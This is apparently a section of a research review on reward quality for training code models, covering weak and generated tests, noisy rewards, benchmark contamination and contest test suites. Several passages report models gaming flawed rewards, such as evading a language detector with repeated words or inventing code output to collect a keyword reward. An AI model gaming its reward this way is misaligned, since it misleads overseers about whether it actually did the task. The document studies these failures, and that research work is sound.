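Zhang's experiment provides only indirect evidence about rewards from generated tests. MBPP's tests stayed the same throughout, so only the coder could change. A trained tester can start writing easier tests or come to share the coder's mistakes, and the experiment doesn't test either possibility. The weak tests also came from people, so the results don't show what effect weak tests written by a model would have.

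The runs were small as well as short. Judging from the number of rewarded programs, each 400-step run used about 6,400 programs, or two groups of eight per step. Each training problem would then have come up only about three times, so the model would have had few chances to learn that a particular wrong program earns a reward.

Larger models may behave differently, and their false passes may be harder to recognise. Zhang had two much larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, judge programs by reading them without running them. When a small model had written the programs, the judges rated a correct program above a false pass 89 and 79 percent of the time. When one of the large models had written them, the figure was between 59 and 64 percent, whichever large model judged. These exploratory comparisons used different sets of programs, so the strength of the model that wrote them may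 not be the only cause of the difference.

### Why random errors average out

Other researchers have added errors to a reward on purpose. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP and sometimes swapped passes and failures in the test results for a whole group of programs. They redrew these errors each time a problem came up.

The effect on training is easy to calculate. The algorithm adjusts the model according to each program's advantage A, its reward relative to the rest of the group. If the results are inverted with probability p, the advantage is A with probability 1 − p and −A with probability p, so its average is

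$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

At 20 percent noise, the average update is 60 percent of its normal size but still in the right direction. At 50 percent noise, it is zero. This calculation leaves out a limit on the size of each update and a fixed penalty for answers without code.

The results roughly fit this. Late in training, the average score was within 1 point of the noise-free run at every noise rate up to 20 percent, and 2 points lower at 30 percent. At 40 percent, the best score during training was about 8 points lower. The evaluation used only 90 problems, and at 20 percent noise the confidence interval includes losses of up to 2.9 points. Random errors lowered scores more when they affected programs individually. At 10 percent noise of that kind, the best score was 86.4 instead of 90.0, but this comparison had only two noisy runs.

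Persistent errors in a test suite don't average out over training as random errors do. If the tests accept any wrong program at random 20 percent of the time, the earlier program that rounds down the mean of a list is rewarded only one time in five, so training makes it less likely. If the suite instead only uses lists with whole-number means, the program is rewarded every time, and training reinforces it. Both suites could have the same false-pass rate, if the weak one always accepts the same fifth of wrong programs.

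In the formula, 1 − 2p is the share of correct programs accepted (1 − p) minus the share of wrong ones accepted (p). Earlier theoretical work by Rad and colleagues predicts that training can succeed if this difference is positive and collapses if it is negative. With MBPP's original tests, the difference is well above zero on average. But if every wrong program a model writes for a particular problem passes that problem's tests, the difference there is zero, and the reward can't steer the model towards the right answer.

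Plesner and colleagues took their noise-free reward from MBPP's original three tests per problem and scored the models with the same kind of tests, so their baseline corresponds to Zhang's weak-test run. Any persistent false passes were present in every run and didn't count as errors. Their title's claim that an imperfect verifier is good enough therefore doesn't extend to a test suite that consistently passes the same wrong solutions. Plesner and colleagues say that their noise experiments don't model such false passes.

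In another experiment, Plesner and colleagues used a language model as a judge to predict whether each test would pass, instead of running the tests. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the final score was 86.9, compared with 88.4 for training on real test results. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked early at 70.4 and fell to 65.2 by the end, while the judge's rewards kept rising. Each judge had only one run, and the rewards and scores came from different problems. Still, three tests per problem were enough to reveal this pattern, which is what verifier drift would look like, even though the judge itself never changed.

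### Errors that follow a rule

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied reward errors that follow a rule rather than occur at random. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums of decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because a computer can check every answer exactly. With an error-free reward, the models' accuracy rose from about 20 to 90 percent.

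False rejections mostly just slowed training. Even when the reward function rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen got around it by switching to Chinese, and OLMo by inserting repeated words that made the language detector misclassify its answers.

When the reward also accepted wrong answers close to the right one, accuracy stopped improving well below its normal level. By about step 50, nearly every wrong answer was a false pass, so almost all programs in a group earned the same reward and the model had little left to learn from.

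The effect on accuracy depended on what the model had to do to earn a false pass. In one experiment, the reward accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly". The model learned to open with that word but still mostly calculated correctly, so its accuracy only levelled off. In another, the rewarded word was "python". The model began writing code in its answers and making up the code's output, and its accuracy fell to near zero. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

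Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by how common the rewarded behaviour is at the start and how often it accompanies correct answers. Common behaviour leads to collapse if it tends to accompany wrong answers and to a plateau if it accompanies right ones. Rare behaviour linked to wrong answers tends to disappear before it can do harm.

The false-pass rate before training was a poor predictor of how well training went. A reward that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer started with fewer false passes than one that accepted them on both sides, but training with it went worse. The one-sided reward probably pushed the model to systematically overestimate or underestimate.

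Basing the reward on an exact check once every ten steps mostly prevented the plateaus, but preventing the collapse required one every two steps. The false passes usually remained, because the model learned to combine the rewarded behaviour with correct reasoning.

In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) found that simple optimisation can produce the same effect, using toy experiments that didn't train a language model.

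### Evidence of harm in Themis

In *Themis* (AAAI 2026), Ye, Liu and colleagues report that false passes harmed code training. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on 10,000 random problems from KodCode, the synthetic dataset that Code-A1 also uses. The rewards quickly approached 1, which left almost no differences in reward for the model to learn from. Its average score fell from 57.2 to 56.7.

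The evidence that false passes caused this is weak. Rewards also approach 1 when problems are easy and the programs are correct, and the paper does not report a measured false-pass rate for these runs. When Ye and colleagues removed problems that were easy or had few tests, the average rose to 57.7. They write that this run still did worse than the untrained model, but their table shows it scoring half a point higher.

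A better comparison is between that filtered run and one that used the same filtered KodCode data with tests from Themis, Ye and colleagues' own generator. In Themis, a language model writes code that produces test inputs, and a reference solution supplies the outputs. The Themis tests raised the average from 57.7 to 58.8. On TACO, a collection of contest problems, replacing the original tests with Themis tests raised the average of all four models they trained by 0.8 to 1.8 points, recalculated from the individual scores. These gains are small and the paper doesn't report variation between seeds, but the average rose in each of these comparisons.

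The KodCode runs also show how MBPP's original tests can hide a difference:

| Training of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | MBPP, base tests | MBPP+ | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5 | 71.7 | 84.1 | 15.9 |
| KodCode, random problems | 84.7 | 71.7 | 82.1 | 16.4 |
| KodCode, filtered problems | 84.0 | 72.1 | 83.6 | 17.5 |
| KodCode, filtered, Themis tests | 84.7 | 72.3 | 84.8 | 19.4 |

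After training on random problems, the model scored 1.2 points higher on MBPP's base tests but no higher on MBPP+. By the earlier calculation, the implied false-pass rate rose from about 42 to 46 percent. This run and the Themis run also got the same score on the base tests, although the Themis run did 3 points better on LiveCodeBench. A change of 1.2 points is only four or five MBPP problems, so this result illustrates the problem but doesn't prove drift.

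### What could explain the different results

The studies differ in the amount of training as well as in the errors. The program counts below are derived from the reported settings or, for Zhang, from the reported results.

| Study | Model size | Programs per run | Errors in the reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | 1 to 1.5B | About 6,400 | Persistent, different for each problem | No clear loss |
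| Plesner and colleagues | 8B | About 200,000 | Random, drawn afresh each time | Little observed loss up to 20 percent noise |
| Egashira and colleagues | 1.7B and 7B | 128,000 | Persistent, one rule for all problems | Delay, plateau or collapse |
| Ye and colleagues | 7B | About 250,000 | Persistent, unmeasured on KodCode | Small losses or smaller gains |

Zhang's models had far less training than the others, which could explain, though perhaps not fully, why they show so little harm. Egashira and colleagues' models had produced only about 12,800 answers by step 50, when the reward that allowed near misses already accepted almost every wrong answer. Zhang's 800-step runs used about as many programs but showed no comparable rise in the acceptance of wrong answers. This comparison is rough because the number and size of the updates also differed.

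A more important difference may be whether one habit earns false passes on many problems. Writing "python" earned a false pass on every sum that Egashira and colleagues set, so each reward strengthened the same behaviour. The gaps in MBPP's tests vary from problem to problem, so a program that mishandles a particular kind of string may pass one problem's tests without giving the model a general way to pass the others. Programs that pass the original tests are also usually correct, which by Egashira and colleagues' account makes collapse unlikely.

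Generated tests could have both kinds of error. If a tester misreads one description, the error may affect only that problem. But if it never tests empty lists, or always rounds down, the coder can repeat the same mistake on many problems and still pass. Generated tests can also have wrong expected outputs, which are rare in MBPP's original tests. This may partly explain why Fan and colleagues' simple generated-test rewards lowered their models' scores while Zhang's weak human tests did no clear harm.

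## How contamination hides the quality of the reward

A program can also pass a benchmark because the model has memorised a solution. If that solution is correct, the program isn't a false pass, but it doesn't show whether the reward taught the model to write good code. Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval by hand to avoid such contamination, but its problems and solutions have been online since 2021.

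### How benchmark problems reach a model

In *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024) searched GitHub for HumanEval's problems and found each one at least 43 times, with a median of 99, often as an exact copy. Training code collected from GitHub will therefore probably include HumanEval unless a filter removes it. Most filters compare text, which works poorly for code because renaming a variable can hide a copy, and two instructions that differ by one word can describe completely different tasks.

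Benchmark problems can also enter a company's training data when users test its model on a benchmark and the company later trains on their requests. Matton and colleagues shortened some HumanEval prompts until the task was ambiguous, then gave them to an unnamed commercial system. The system still returned HumanEval's exact solutions.

Training problems written by language models can also resemble benchmark problems. Matton and colleagues found many equivalents of HumanEval problems in evol-instruct, a collection of 110,000 such problems that WizardCoder and other models trained on. When they added evol-instruct to the training of Command R, a model from their company, Cohere, its HumanEval score rose by 9 percent and its MBPP score by 2 percent. Its score on LBPP, a new benchmark they wrote, didn't change. Leakage could explain these results, but LBPP is also harder, and practice on short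 exercises may not help with harder problems.

The problems used for reinforcement learning can overlap with benchmarks too. *ReMaRL* (Shibaev, Biktimirov and colleagues, 2026) checked about 10,000 KodCode problems prepared for this purpose. One is nearly identical to HumanEval problem 117, which asks for the words in a string that have a given number of consonants. Both versions name the function `select_words` and include the example `select_words('Mary had a little lamb', 4)`, which returns `['little']`. The two reference solutions differ, so a filter that compared only solutions could miss the overlap.

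Shibaev and colleagues set aside 156 problems in total, but some are uncertain matches or common exercises rather than confirmed leaks. They didn't measure the effect on scores. One leaked problem is worth at most 0.6 points on HumanEval, far too little to explain the 9.3 points that Code-A1's smallest coder gained on HumanEval+ after training on KodCode problems. Code-A1's control trained on the same problems, so any overlap should affect both runs about equally.

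A benchmark can also influence a model without entering its training data, if developers repeatedly use it to choose between versions. Matton and colleagues compare this to p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report the most favourable one. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, and chance moves each one's score by about 2 points. On average, the highest of the ten scores will be about 3 points too high. Selection also favours checkpoints whose mistakes the benchmark misses, because false passes raise the score as much as correct programs do.

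### How much older models had seen

Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, measured the overlap directly for older models with public training data. They compared each benchmark's reference solutions with every stretch of training code of the same length, and scored each pair by how few character edits would turn one into the other. They then ran the 500 closest matches through a plagiarism detector that compares program structure and ignores variable names. They counted a solution as seen if either score was a perfect 100.

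By this measure, 20.8 percent of MBPP's solutions and 18.9 percent of HumanEval's were in the Stack, the training data of the StarCoderBase models, even though the Stack's creators had already filtered it for both benchmarks by matching text. The largest StarCoderBase model solved 72 percent of the tenth of MBPP problems whose solutions most resembled its training data, but 22 percent of the tenth whose solutions resembled it least.

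StarCoderBase had trained on solutions to 104 MBPP problems. It solved 71.2 percent of those problems, compared with 33.8 percent of the rest. Those problems might have been easier, since easy problems may have more common solutions, so Riddell and colleagues checked how another model did on them. CodeGen-NL-16B had trained on a different dataset, which contained only two of the 104 solutions. It solved 11.5 percent of the 104 problems and 19.6 percent of MBPP overall, so those problems were not easier for a model that mostly hadn't trained on their solutions.

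The matching both overcounts and undercounts contamination. One "perfect" match for a function that counts positive numbers counts numbers that are zero or below. The search also looked for only one solution per problem, so it missed other correct solutions in the data. Exposure doesn't guarantee success, since StarCoderBase failed some problems even though similar solutions appeared ten or more times in its training data. The percentages come from models that are now several generations old.

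### Base models that recite HumanEval

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tests for memorisation without access to the training data. It studies base models, which have learned to continue text but haven't yet been trained to act as assistants. The prompt contains three solved HumanEval problems and a fourth to solve. Generation normally stops after the answer, but this test lets the model continue for up to 1,024 tokens and checks whether it writes out HumanEval problems that weren't in the prompt.

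A problem counts as leaked only if the model reproduces its full signature, docstring and reference solution. Differences in capitalisation and spacing don't matter, but a single renamed variable rules out a match. Some matches leave little doubt that the text came from the benchmark. For example, after solving problem 66, MiMo-V2.5-Base wrote out problem 67 and its solution, including the original's misspelling of "example" as "examble".

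The table shows results in percent for four recent open base models. The "adjusted" column gives the HumanEval score after counting every leaked problem as wrong.

| Base model | Problem and solution leaked | Problem text leaked | HumanEval score | Adjusted | HumanEval+ score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy3-preview-Base | 6.7 | 18.9 | 88.7 | 82.6 | 77.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 9.1 | 22.0 | 76.4 | 67.8 | 70.7 |
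| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 73.8 | 78.0 | 98.8 | 25.8 | 84.6 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 96.3 | 98.2 | 100.0 | 3.7 | 84.8 |

The adjusted score doesn't estimate what a model could do without contamination, because the model might have solved some leaked problems anyway. MiMo recited 121 of the 164 problems, but it also passed about 98 percent of the other 43. It may have memorised those too without reciting them, or it may be able to solve nearly all of HumanEval unaided. Hy3 passed about 90 percent of both the recited problems and the others, so there is little sign that recall raised its score.

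MBPP appears to have leaked much less. The complete-match rate is at most 0.4 percent for three of the models and 9.2 percent for ERNIE. But each model got only 256 tokens and one attempt per MBPP problem, compared with 1,024 tokens and four attempts for HumanEval, so some of the difference may come from a weaker test for leakage.

None of the training experiments described earlier starts from any of these four models, and many use Qwen2.5-Coder models. The results show that contamination varies widely between models, so researchers need to measure it for the model they intend to train.

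### What recall does to a measurement of drift

Suppose a model recalls a passing solution for a share m of a benchmark's problems, and passes a share u of the rest. Its score is then

$$s = m + (1-m)u$$

If a bad reward lowers u by 10 points and leaves the model's memory intact, the score falls by 10(1 − m) points. The drop is 9.1 points when m is 9 percent, roughly DeepSeek's leak rate, but 2.6 points when m is 74 percent, roughly MiMo's. A drop of 2.6 points is about four HumanEval problems, which could easily be chance. Even u includes some false passes, so contamination adds to the uncertainty that weak tests already cause.

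Training may also change m. A model may recite a solution on some attempts and write its own on others. If the recited solutions pass more often, training will make recitation more common, provided the training problems are similar enough to trigger the same memory. Suppose m rises from 40 to 50 percent while u falls from 60 to 55 percent. The score rises from 76 to 77.5, although the model has become worse at the problems it hasn't memorised.

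A control run helps because both runs start with the same memorised solutions, so a difference between their final scores is still evidence about the rewards. But contamination makes that difference smaller and harder to detect. Scoring only the problems that the model doesn't recite would avoid this, but for MiMo it would leave 43 HumanEval problems, which gives a standard error of almost 7 points at a pass rate of 72 percent.

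Memorised tests can also make a tester look better than it is. A tester that reproduces one of MBPP's public tests will agree with the reference solution, as CURE and ZeroCoder require, without having to work out the expected output. If a tester reproduces correct tests for 35 percent of a benchmark's problems and writes correct tests for 60 percent of the rest, its measured accuracy is 74 percent. On new training problems, where it has no memorised tests, only 60 percent of the tests used to compute the reward would be correct.

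*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found that ERNIE reproduced the description and all the visible tests for 35.4 percent of MBPP+ problems, while the other three models did so for 2.6 percent or less. A model can produce identical tests without having memorized them, though, because people and models often choose the same obvious inputs.

Models may also memorise tests that are not included in the problem. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated an earlier study of Kimi-K3.1-Pro on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach and gives no vocal ranges. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, its list included all four ranges that the hidden tests check. While solving tasks normally, the model stated apparent hidden requirements on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. An automatic judge identified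 these cases, so the counts are approximate.

### Why extra tests don't solve the problem

HumanEval+ and MBPP+ reuse problems that were already public, so a correct solution the model has memorized also passes their extra tests. MiMo reproduced the problem text for 72.0 percent of HumanEval+, nearly the same as for HumanEval. Its complete-match rate was only 7.9 percent, probably because HumanEval+ has different reference solutions and the model memorized the old ones.

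A memorized solution can look like a false pass, because a model that recites one of HumanEval's faulty original solutions will pass the base tests and may fail the extra ones. ERNIE scores 100 percent on HumanEval and 84.8 percent on HumanEval+, so by the calculation used earlier for GPT-4, the base tests accept all of its wrong programs. The implied false-pass rates are 92 percent for MiMo, 49 percent for Hy3 and 19 percent for DeepSeek.

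These rates are rough, because each score is the best result from several prompt formats. The explanation is also only a guess, since *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* doesn't report which HumanEval+ problems the models failed. But it matters for measuring drift, because if training made a model more likely to recite HumanEval's original solutions, the gap between its base and extra scores could widen even though it had learned no new mistakes from the reward.

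Errors in MBPP+ can have the opposite effect. A model that had memorised the faulty reference solution for problem 806, about the longest run of capital letters, would pass every extra test, while a model that solved the problem correctly would fail.

### Gains from random rewards

Experiments in mathematics show how much a score can rise when the reward contains no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. Before this training, the model solved 49.4 percent of them.

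| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Given for correct answers | 29.1 |
| Given for matching the model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Given for matching a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Given at random, half the time | 21.4 |
| Given for putting an answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Someone who saw only the score after training might conclude that random rewards were nearly as good as rewards based on correct answers. But the effect depended heavily on the model. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from random or wrong rewards, and some got worse. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) likewise found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on only two kinds of task.

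By the earlier formula for noisy rewards, rewarding answers by coin toss should have no effect on average. In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to the training algorithm's limit on the size of each update. Suppose an update can raise a token's probability by at most a fifth. A token at 2 percent can rise only to 2.4 percent, while one at 90 percent never reaches the limit, because a probability can't exceed 100 percent. The limit therefore restricts increases in rare choices more than in common ones, which can strengthen the model's existing tendencies.

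Qwen2.5-Math often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it. The share of answers with such code rose from 65 to over 90 percent during training with spurious rewards. Before training, 60.9 percent of answers with code were correct, compared with 28.0 percent of those without. If these two rates had stayed the same, a rise to 90 percent would have increased the score by only about 8 points, to 57.6. The actual gain was 21.4 points, so the model must also have become more accurate when it wrote code, when it didn't, or both.

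Memorisation may explain part of the rest. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy rewards, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 percent of MATH-500's problems from the first 60 percent of their text, while Llama3.1-8B could complete 3.8 percent. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the training on newly made calculation problems. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, while random and incorrect rewards produced at most small, unstable gains. The review treats the cause as unsettled, partly because others argue that the effect of the update limit is too small and have seen gains in models outside the Qwen family.

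Shao and colleagues tested only mathematics, so their results don't show that random rewards would raise a HumanEval or MBPP score. A bad reward for code can also lower scores, as Fan and colleagues' two simplest rewards did for every model on MBPP. But most of the MBPP gains in the papers on training a coder and tester together are only a few points, and a much weaker version of the MATH-500 effect could account for them. Training the same model on the same problems with random rewards would show how much of a gain requires no information from the tests.

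### Fresh problems and release dates

Matton and colleagues created LBPP (Less Basic Python Problems) to test models on problems they couldn't have memorised. Programmers with contest experience wrote 161 problems, and reviewers checked that each was original and not easily found online. The programmers also had to write problems that a strong internal model couldn't solve.

That last requirement makes the results hard to interpret. Mistral Large scored 92 percent on HumanEval and 50 percent on LBPP, but much of this drop would have occurred without contamination, because LBPP's problems are harder. The changes in ranking are somewhat better evidence. Mistral Large fell from first to fifth among 28 models, and Claude 3 Haiku from eighth to fourteenth. But a model can also fall in the ranking because it is worse at hard problems, and with 161 problems, some of the changes will be noise.

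LBPP also has a median of only four tests per problem, so a rise in its score could still come from more false passes. Matton and colleagues published its problems and solutions and expected them to leak into training data eventually, as those of HumanEval and MBPP had.

LiveCodeBench (Jain et al., 2024) addresses contamination by continually adding new contest problems and recording their release dates, so researchers can score a model only on problems published after its training data was collected. Shao and colleagues' results on AIME, an annual American mathematics contest, suggest that such cut-offs can make a large difference. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points on the 2024 contest. On the 2025 contest, whose questions were written after the model's training data ended, none of the rewards that ignored the correct answers raised its score by more than 4.5 points.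 The comparison is imprecise because each year's contest has only 30 problems, but the two contests should be closer in difficulty than HumanEval and LBPP are.

For a model trained with generated tests, the cut-off date for benchmark problems has to come after both the base model's training data and the reinforcement-learning problems. Otherwise a problem could be new to the base model but appear in the reinforcement-learning set. Even a problem published after both may be a variation on an old one, and developers can still use recent problems to choose between checkpoints. A late cut-off also leaves fewer problems, which makes small changes harder to detect, and it doesn't make the remaining problems' tests more thorough.

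## Contest problems with stronger hidden tests

Even a new problem can have weak tests. Programming contests regularly produce new problems, and their organisers have good reason to test submissions thoroughly, since a wrong program that passes can change who wins.

A contest problem requires a complete program that reads an input and prints an answer within time and memory limits. Sites such as Codeforces publish the problems but mostly not the tests, so researchers usually have to make their own. DeepMind's CodeContests, a collection of 13,610 problems used to train its AlphaCode model, reaches about 100 tests per problem by mutating existing inputs.

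Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeContests+*, checked 1.18 million generated tests from CodeContests and found that only 67.1 percent had inputs that met the constraints in their problem's description. A correct program may crash or print nonsense on the rest.

### How to build a contest suite

Suppose a problem gives a list of up to 200,000 whole numbers, none above two billion, and a target. A solution has to print the positions of two numbers that add up to the target. According to the description, such a pair always exists. A thorough test suite for this problem needs three small programs called a generator, a validator and a checker. In recent methods, a language model writes all three.

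The generator is a program that produces test inputs. A language model writes this program because it can't reliably type out a list of 200,000 numbers itself. In CodeContests+, the model also writes roughly 20 commands that set the size and kind of input. Running a command again with a different random seed gives another test, and a reference solution supplies the expected output.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *AutoCode*, generate several kinds of input:

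- Small inputs, such as every list of up to four numbers between 0 and 3 that contains a matching pair. These cover most simple edge cases.
- Random and extreme inputs. Two numbers close to two billion have a sum that doesn't fit in a 32-bit integer, so a program that uses one gets the wrong total.
- Slow-running inputs. If the only matching pair is at the end of a list of 200,000 numbers, a program that tries every pair in order makes about 20 billion comparisons. A better method needs a few million steps.

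These kinds overlap a good deal. When Zhou and colleagues left out one kind at a time, the share of wrong programs that AutoCode's suites accepted rose from 1.3 percent to between 1.4 and 1.7 percent, with a margin of error of about 0.2 points on each figure.

The validator rejects illegal inputs, such as a list with no matching pair. EvalPlus's contracts do the same, but Liu and colleagues wrote them by hand. AutoCode has a model write three validators and keeps the one that best separates 10 legal inputs from 30 almost legal ones.

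Validators can be wrong too. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes two faulty ones from CodeContests+. One rejected the value 0, an edge case the problem allowed. The other accepted almost two million pairs of friends in a problem with a limit of 100,000, so a correct program could run out of time. Such faults seem to be uncommon. On a sample of 2,000 problems, 99.7 percent of CodeContests+'s tests passed the paper's corrected validators, compared with 71.4 percent for CodeContests.

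The checker decides whether an output is right. For the list `[1, 3, 2, 2]` and the target 4, positions 1 and 2 are a correct answer, and so are positions 3 and 4. Comparing the output with a single stored answer would reject one of them. According to Wang, Liu and colleagues, about a quarter of Codeforces problems accept more than one answer.

### Attacks on accepted programs

Codeforces also lets contestants attack each other's programs during a contest. A contestant gains points for finding a legal input that breaks a rival's accepted program and loses points for a failed attempt. *Codehacks* (Hort and Moonen, 2025) collects records of about a million attempts, of which roughly 40 percent succeeded. Most successful attacks made the program give a wrong answer, and about one in five made it too slow.

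CodeHacker automates these attacks. It gives a language model a problem and a wrong program that the existing tests accept. The model reads the program, tries small inputs on it to confirm a suspected bug, and writes a generator for a larger attack. An attack counts only if the validator allows the input, the reference solution handles it, and the target program fails on it.

DeepSeek V3.2 broke 64.8 percent of the target programs when it reasoned before answering, and 23.8 percent when it didn't. GPT-5-Mini broke 51.4 percent. Every target was incorrect according to the official verdict, so even the best model failed to break about a third of the incorrect programs.

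### True positive and true negative rates

A test suite's true positive rate is the share of correct programs it accepts, and its true negative rate is the share of wrong programs it rejects. If a suite accepts 96 of 100 correct programs and rejects 85 of 100 wrong ones, its true positive rate is 96 percent and its true negative rate is 85 percent. It accepts the other 15 wrong programs, so its false-pass rate is 15 percent.

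Neither rate means much alone. A suite that rejects every program has a true negative rate of 100 percent. Illegal tests bring a suite closer to rejecting everything, because they can fail correct programs as well as wrong ones.

The share of accepted programs that are wrong also depends on how often the coder is right. If half of the coder's programs are correct, about 14 percent of the programs the example suite accepts are wrong. If only a tenth are correct, the suite accepts 9.6 correct programs and 13.5 wrong ones out of every 100 written, so 58 percent of the accepted programs are wrong. A suite that works well on easy problems can therefore provide a poor reward signal on hard ones.

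### More tests and better tests

Adding tests can only make a suite stricter, because a program has to pass all of them. Wang, Liu and colleagues released CodeContests+ in five sizes, for which they ran each generator command between one and five times. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeContests-O*, measured three of these versions alongside their own suite on about 11 million human submissions:

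| Suite | Tests per problem | True positive rate | True negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 96 | 85.2% | 81.5% |
| CodeContests+, commands run once | 25 | 85.7% | 86.0% |
| CodeContests+, three times | 62 | 85.1% | 88.8% |
| CodeContests+, five times | 97 | 83.8% | 89.4% |
| CodeContests-O, before feedback | – | 86.0% | 89.4% |
| CodeContests-O, final | 40 | 89.4% | 90.9% |

Going from one run to five raises the true negative rate by 3.3 points but lowers the true positive rate by 1.8 points. Between three runs and five, the true negative rate rises by only 0.5 points while the true positive rate falls by 1.2. Repeating a command mostly produces inputs that test the same things, and every extra input is another chance for a faulty validator or checker to fail a correct program.

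Cai and colleagues improve the generator instead. They run its tests on programs known to be correct or incorrect and show GPT-5 the cases where the tests gave the wrong verdict. GPT-5 edits the generator, its commands and the checker for up to three rounds. The final suite has less than half as many tests as the largest version of CodeContests+ and does better on both rates.

Part of this improvement may not carry over to new programs. The paper describes no separate set of submissions for the final measurement, which probably used the same programs that guided the revisions. The version before any feedback avoids this problem, and it already rejected 89.4 percent of wrong programs. Feedback added only 1.5 points to that rate and 3.3 to the other rate.

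### The same suites on other submissions

A suite's true positive and true negative rates can differ a lot between papers. The next table gives both in percent, with the true positive rate first. HardTests, another generated suite, concentrates on difficult inputs.

| Suite | Cai and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | Shi and colleagues, single-answer problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 85.2 / 81.5 | 53.7 / 92.3 | 99.0 / 76.3 |
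| CodeContests+ | 83.8 / 89.4 | 68.4 / 91.4 | 96.0 / 85.7 |
| HardTests | 68.1 / 89.2 | 74.2 / 87.9 | 98.3 / 79.3 |
| AutoCode | – | 85.9 / 96.3 | – |
| CodeContests+ with CodeHacker's attacks | – | – | 95.9 / 96.3 |

The papers chose their submissions differently. Zhou and colleagues drew 26 human programs for each of 7,538 problems, half of them correct. Cai and colleagues first discarded programs that failed to run on a problem's public tests and supposedly correct programs that failed those tests. Shi and colleagues used only C++ programs and removed illegal tests from every suite before comparing them.

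That last step explains much of the contrast for CodeContests. In Zhou and colleagues' measurement, the original suite rejects slightly more wrong programs than CodeContests+, but it also rejects almost half of the correct ones. With its illegal tests removed, the suite accepts nearly every correct program but also accepts almost a quarter of the wrong ones.

The 85.2 percent true positive rate for CodeContests is harder to reconcile with other results. Wang, Liu and colleagues used 1.72 million submissions to 10,166 problems, with up to 100 correct and 100 wrong programs for each. On more than 4,000 of those problems, CodeContests accepted at most a tenth of the correct programs, so its average true positive rate across problems could be no higher than about 65 percent. Different checkers or submission filtering may explain the gap. The improvement from 81.5 to 90.9 percent is a comparison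 within one paper, and neither figure is a fixed property of the suite.

The 96.3 percent for CodeHacker's attacks also calls for some caution. The attacks targeted wrong programs from the same collection, so they might catch fewer mistakes in programs from elsewhere.

### When the official verdict is wrong

All these rates are measured against the contest site's own verdict, but official tests also miss errors. Hort and Moonen report that Kaibo Liu and colleagues (2023) ran randomly generated tests on 541,552 programs that AtCoder, another contest site, had accepted for 939 problems. The tests exposed wrong programs for 43.1 percent of the problems.

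A problem counts toward the 43.1 percent if even one of its programs is wrong, so the figure isn't the share of programs that were wrong. A later dataset, TrickyBugs, contains 3,043 of the wrong programs, about 0.6 percent of all the programs examined. The true share is higher, because TrickyBugs includes only a subset of the wrong programs found, and random tests won't have found every one.

Some programs that count against a suite's true positive rate may therefore actually be wrong. Shi and colleagues interpret their strengthened suite's lower true positive rate this way. Their evidence is indirect. Experts checked 600 randomly chosen attacks and found that all were legal and broke their targets, but those targets were already known to be wrong.

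*LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) calls robust test suites "notoriously hard" to create, so it sends programs to official judges such as Codeforces instead of building its own suites. But *AetherCode* (2025) notes that Codeforces forbids automated crawling of its judging pages and limits how often anyone can submit, which makes this approach impractical for large experiments.

AetherCode uses human experts instead. Its 456 problems come from major contests such as the International Olympiad in Informatics, and its developers collected more than 30,000 human-written programs for them. After tests were generated automatically, 67 experienced contestants wrote more to break the wrong programs that still passed. A separate team of contest medallists then reviewed the test suites.

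The final tests accept every correct program in the collection and reject every wrong one. The experts wrote tests until they met this demanding standard, so the 100 percent figures are weak evidence of how the tests would handle new programs. Some problems may have only 20 wrong programs. Even if those were a fresh random sample, rejecting all 20 would be consistent with a false-pass rate of up to about 14 percent. The expert review matters most for such problems, but the paper has no comparable measurement of its effect.

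### How thorough are LiveCodeBench's tests?

LiveCodeBench appears in most of the training experiments described so far. Its problems come from three contest platforms (*LiveCodeBench*, 2024). They have release dates, which help against contamination but give no information about the tests.

Other papers say LiveCodeBench's hidden tests were built semi-automatically, but they disagree about how good the tests are. Wang, Liu and colleagues write that experts designed tests for some of the problems, and that these tests cover more than those in HumanEval or MBPP. *AetherCode* groups LiveCodeBench with benchmarks that generate tests by naive methods such as random mutation. Neither paper measures how many wrong programs the tests accept, and there seems to be no published false-pass rate for the benchmark.

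The evidence of false rejections is better. *GVS5H* (2026) found that LiveCodeBench compares each output with one stored answer, even on problems that accept several. Its evaluator also runs each program inside its own process and replaces normal input with a substitute that can make correct programs fail. Correcting these faults raised every score in the paper. A further check of 11,800 stored results found another 25 programs that passed every hidden test when run normally, so the remaining errors of this kind are rare. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (2025) describes a correct algorithm that failed only because of the required output format.

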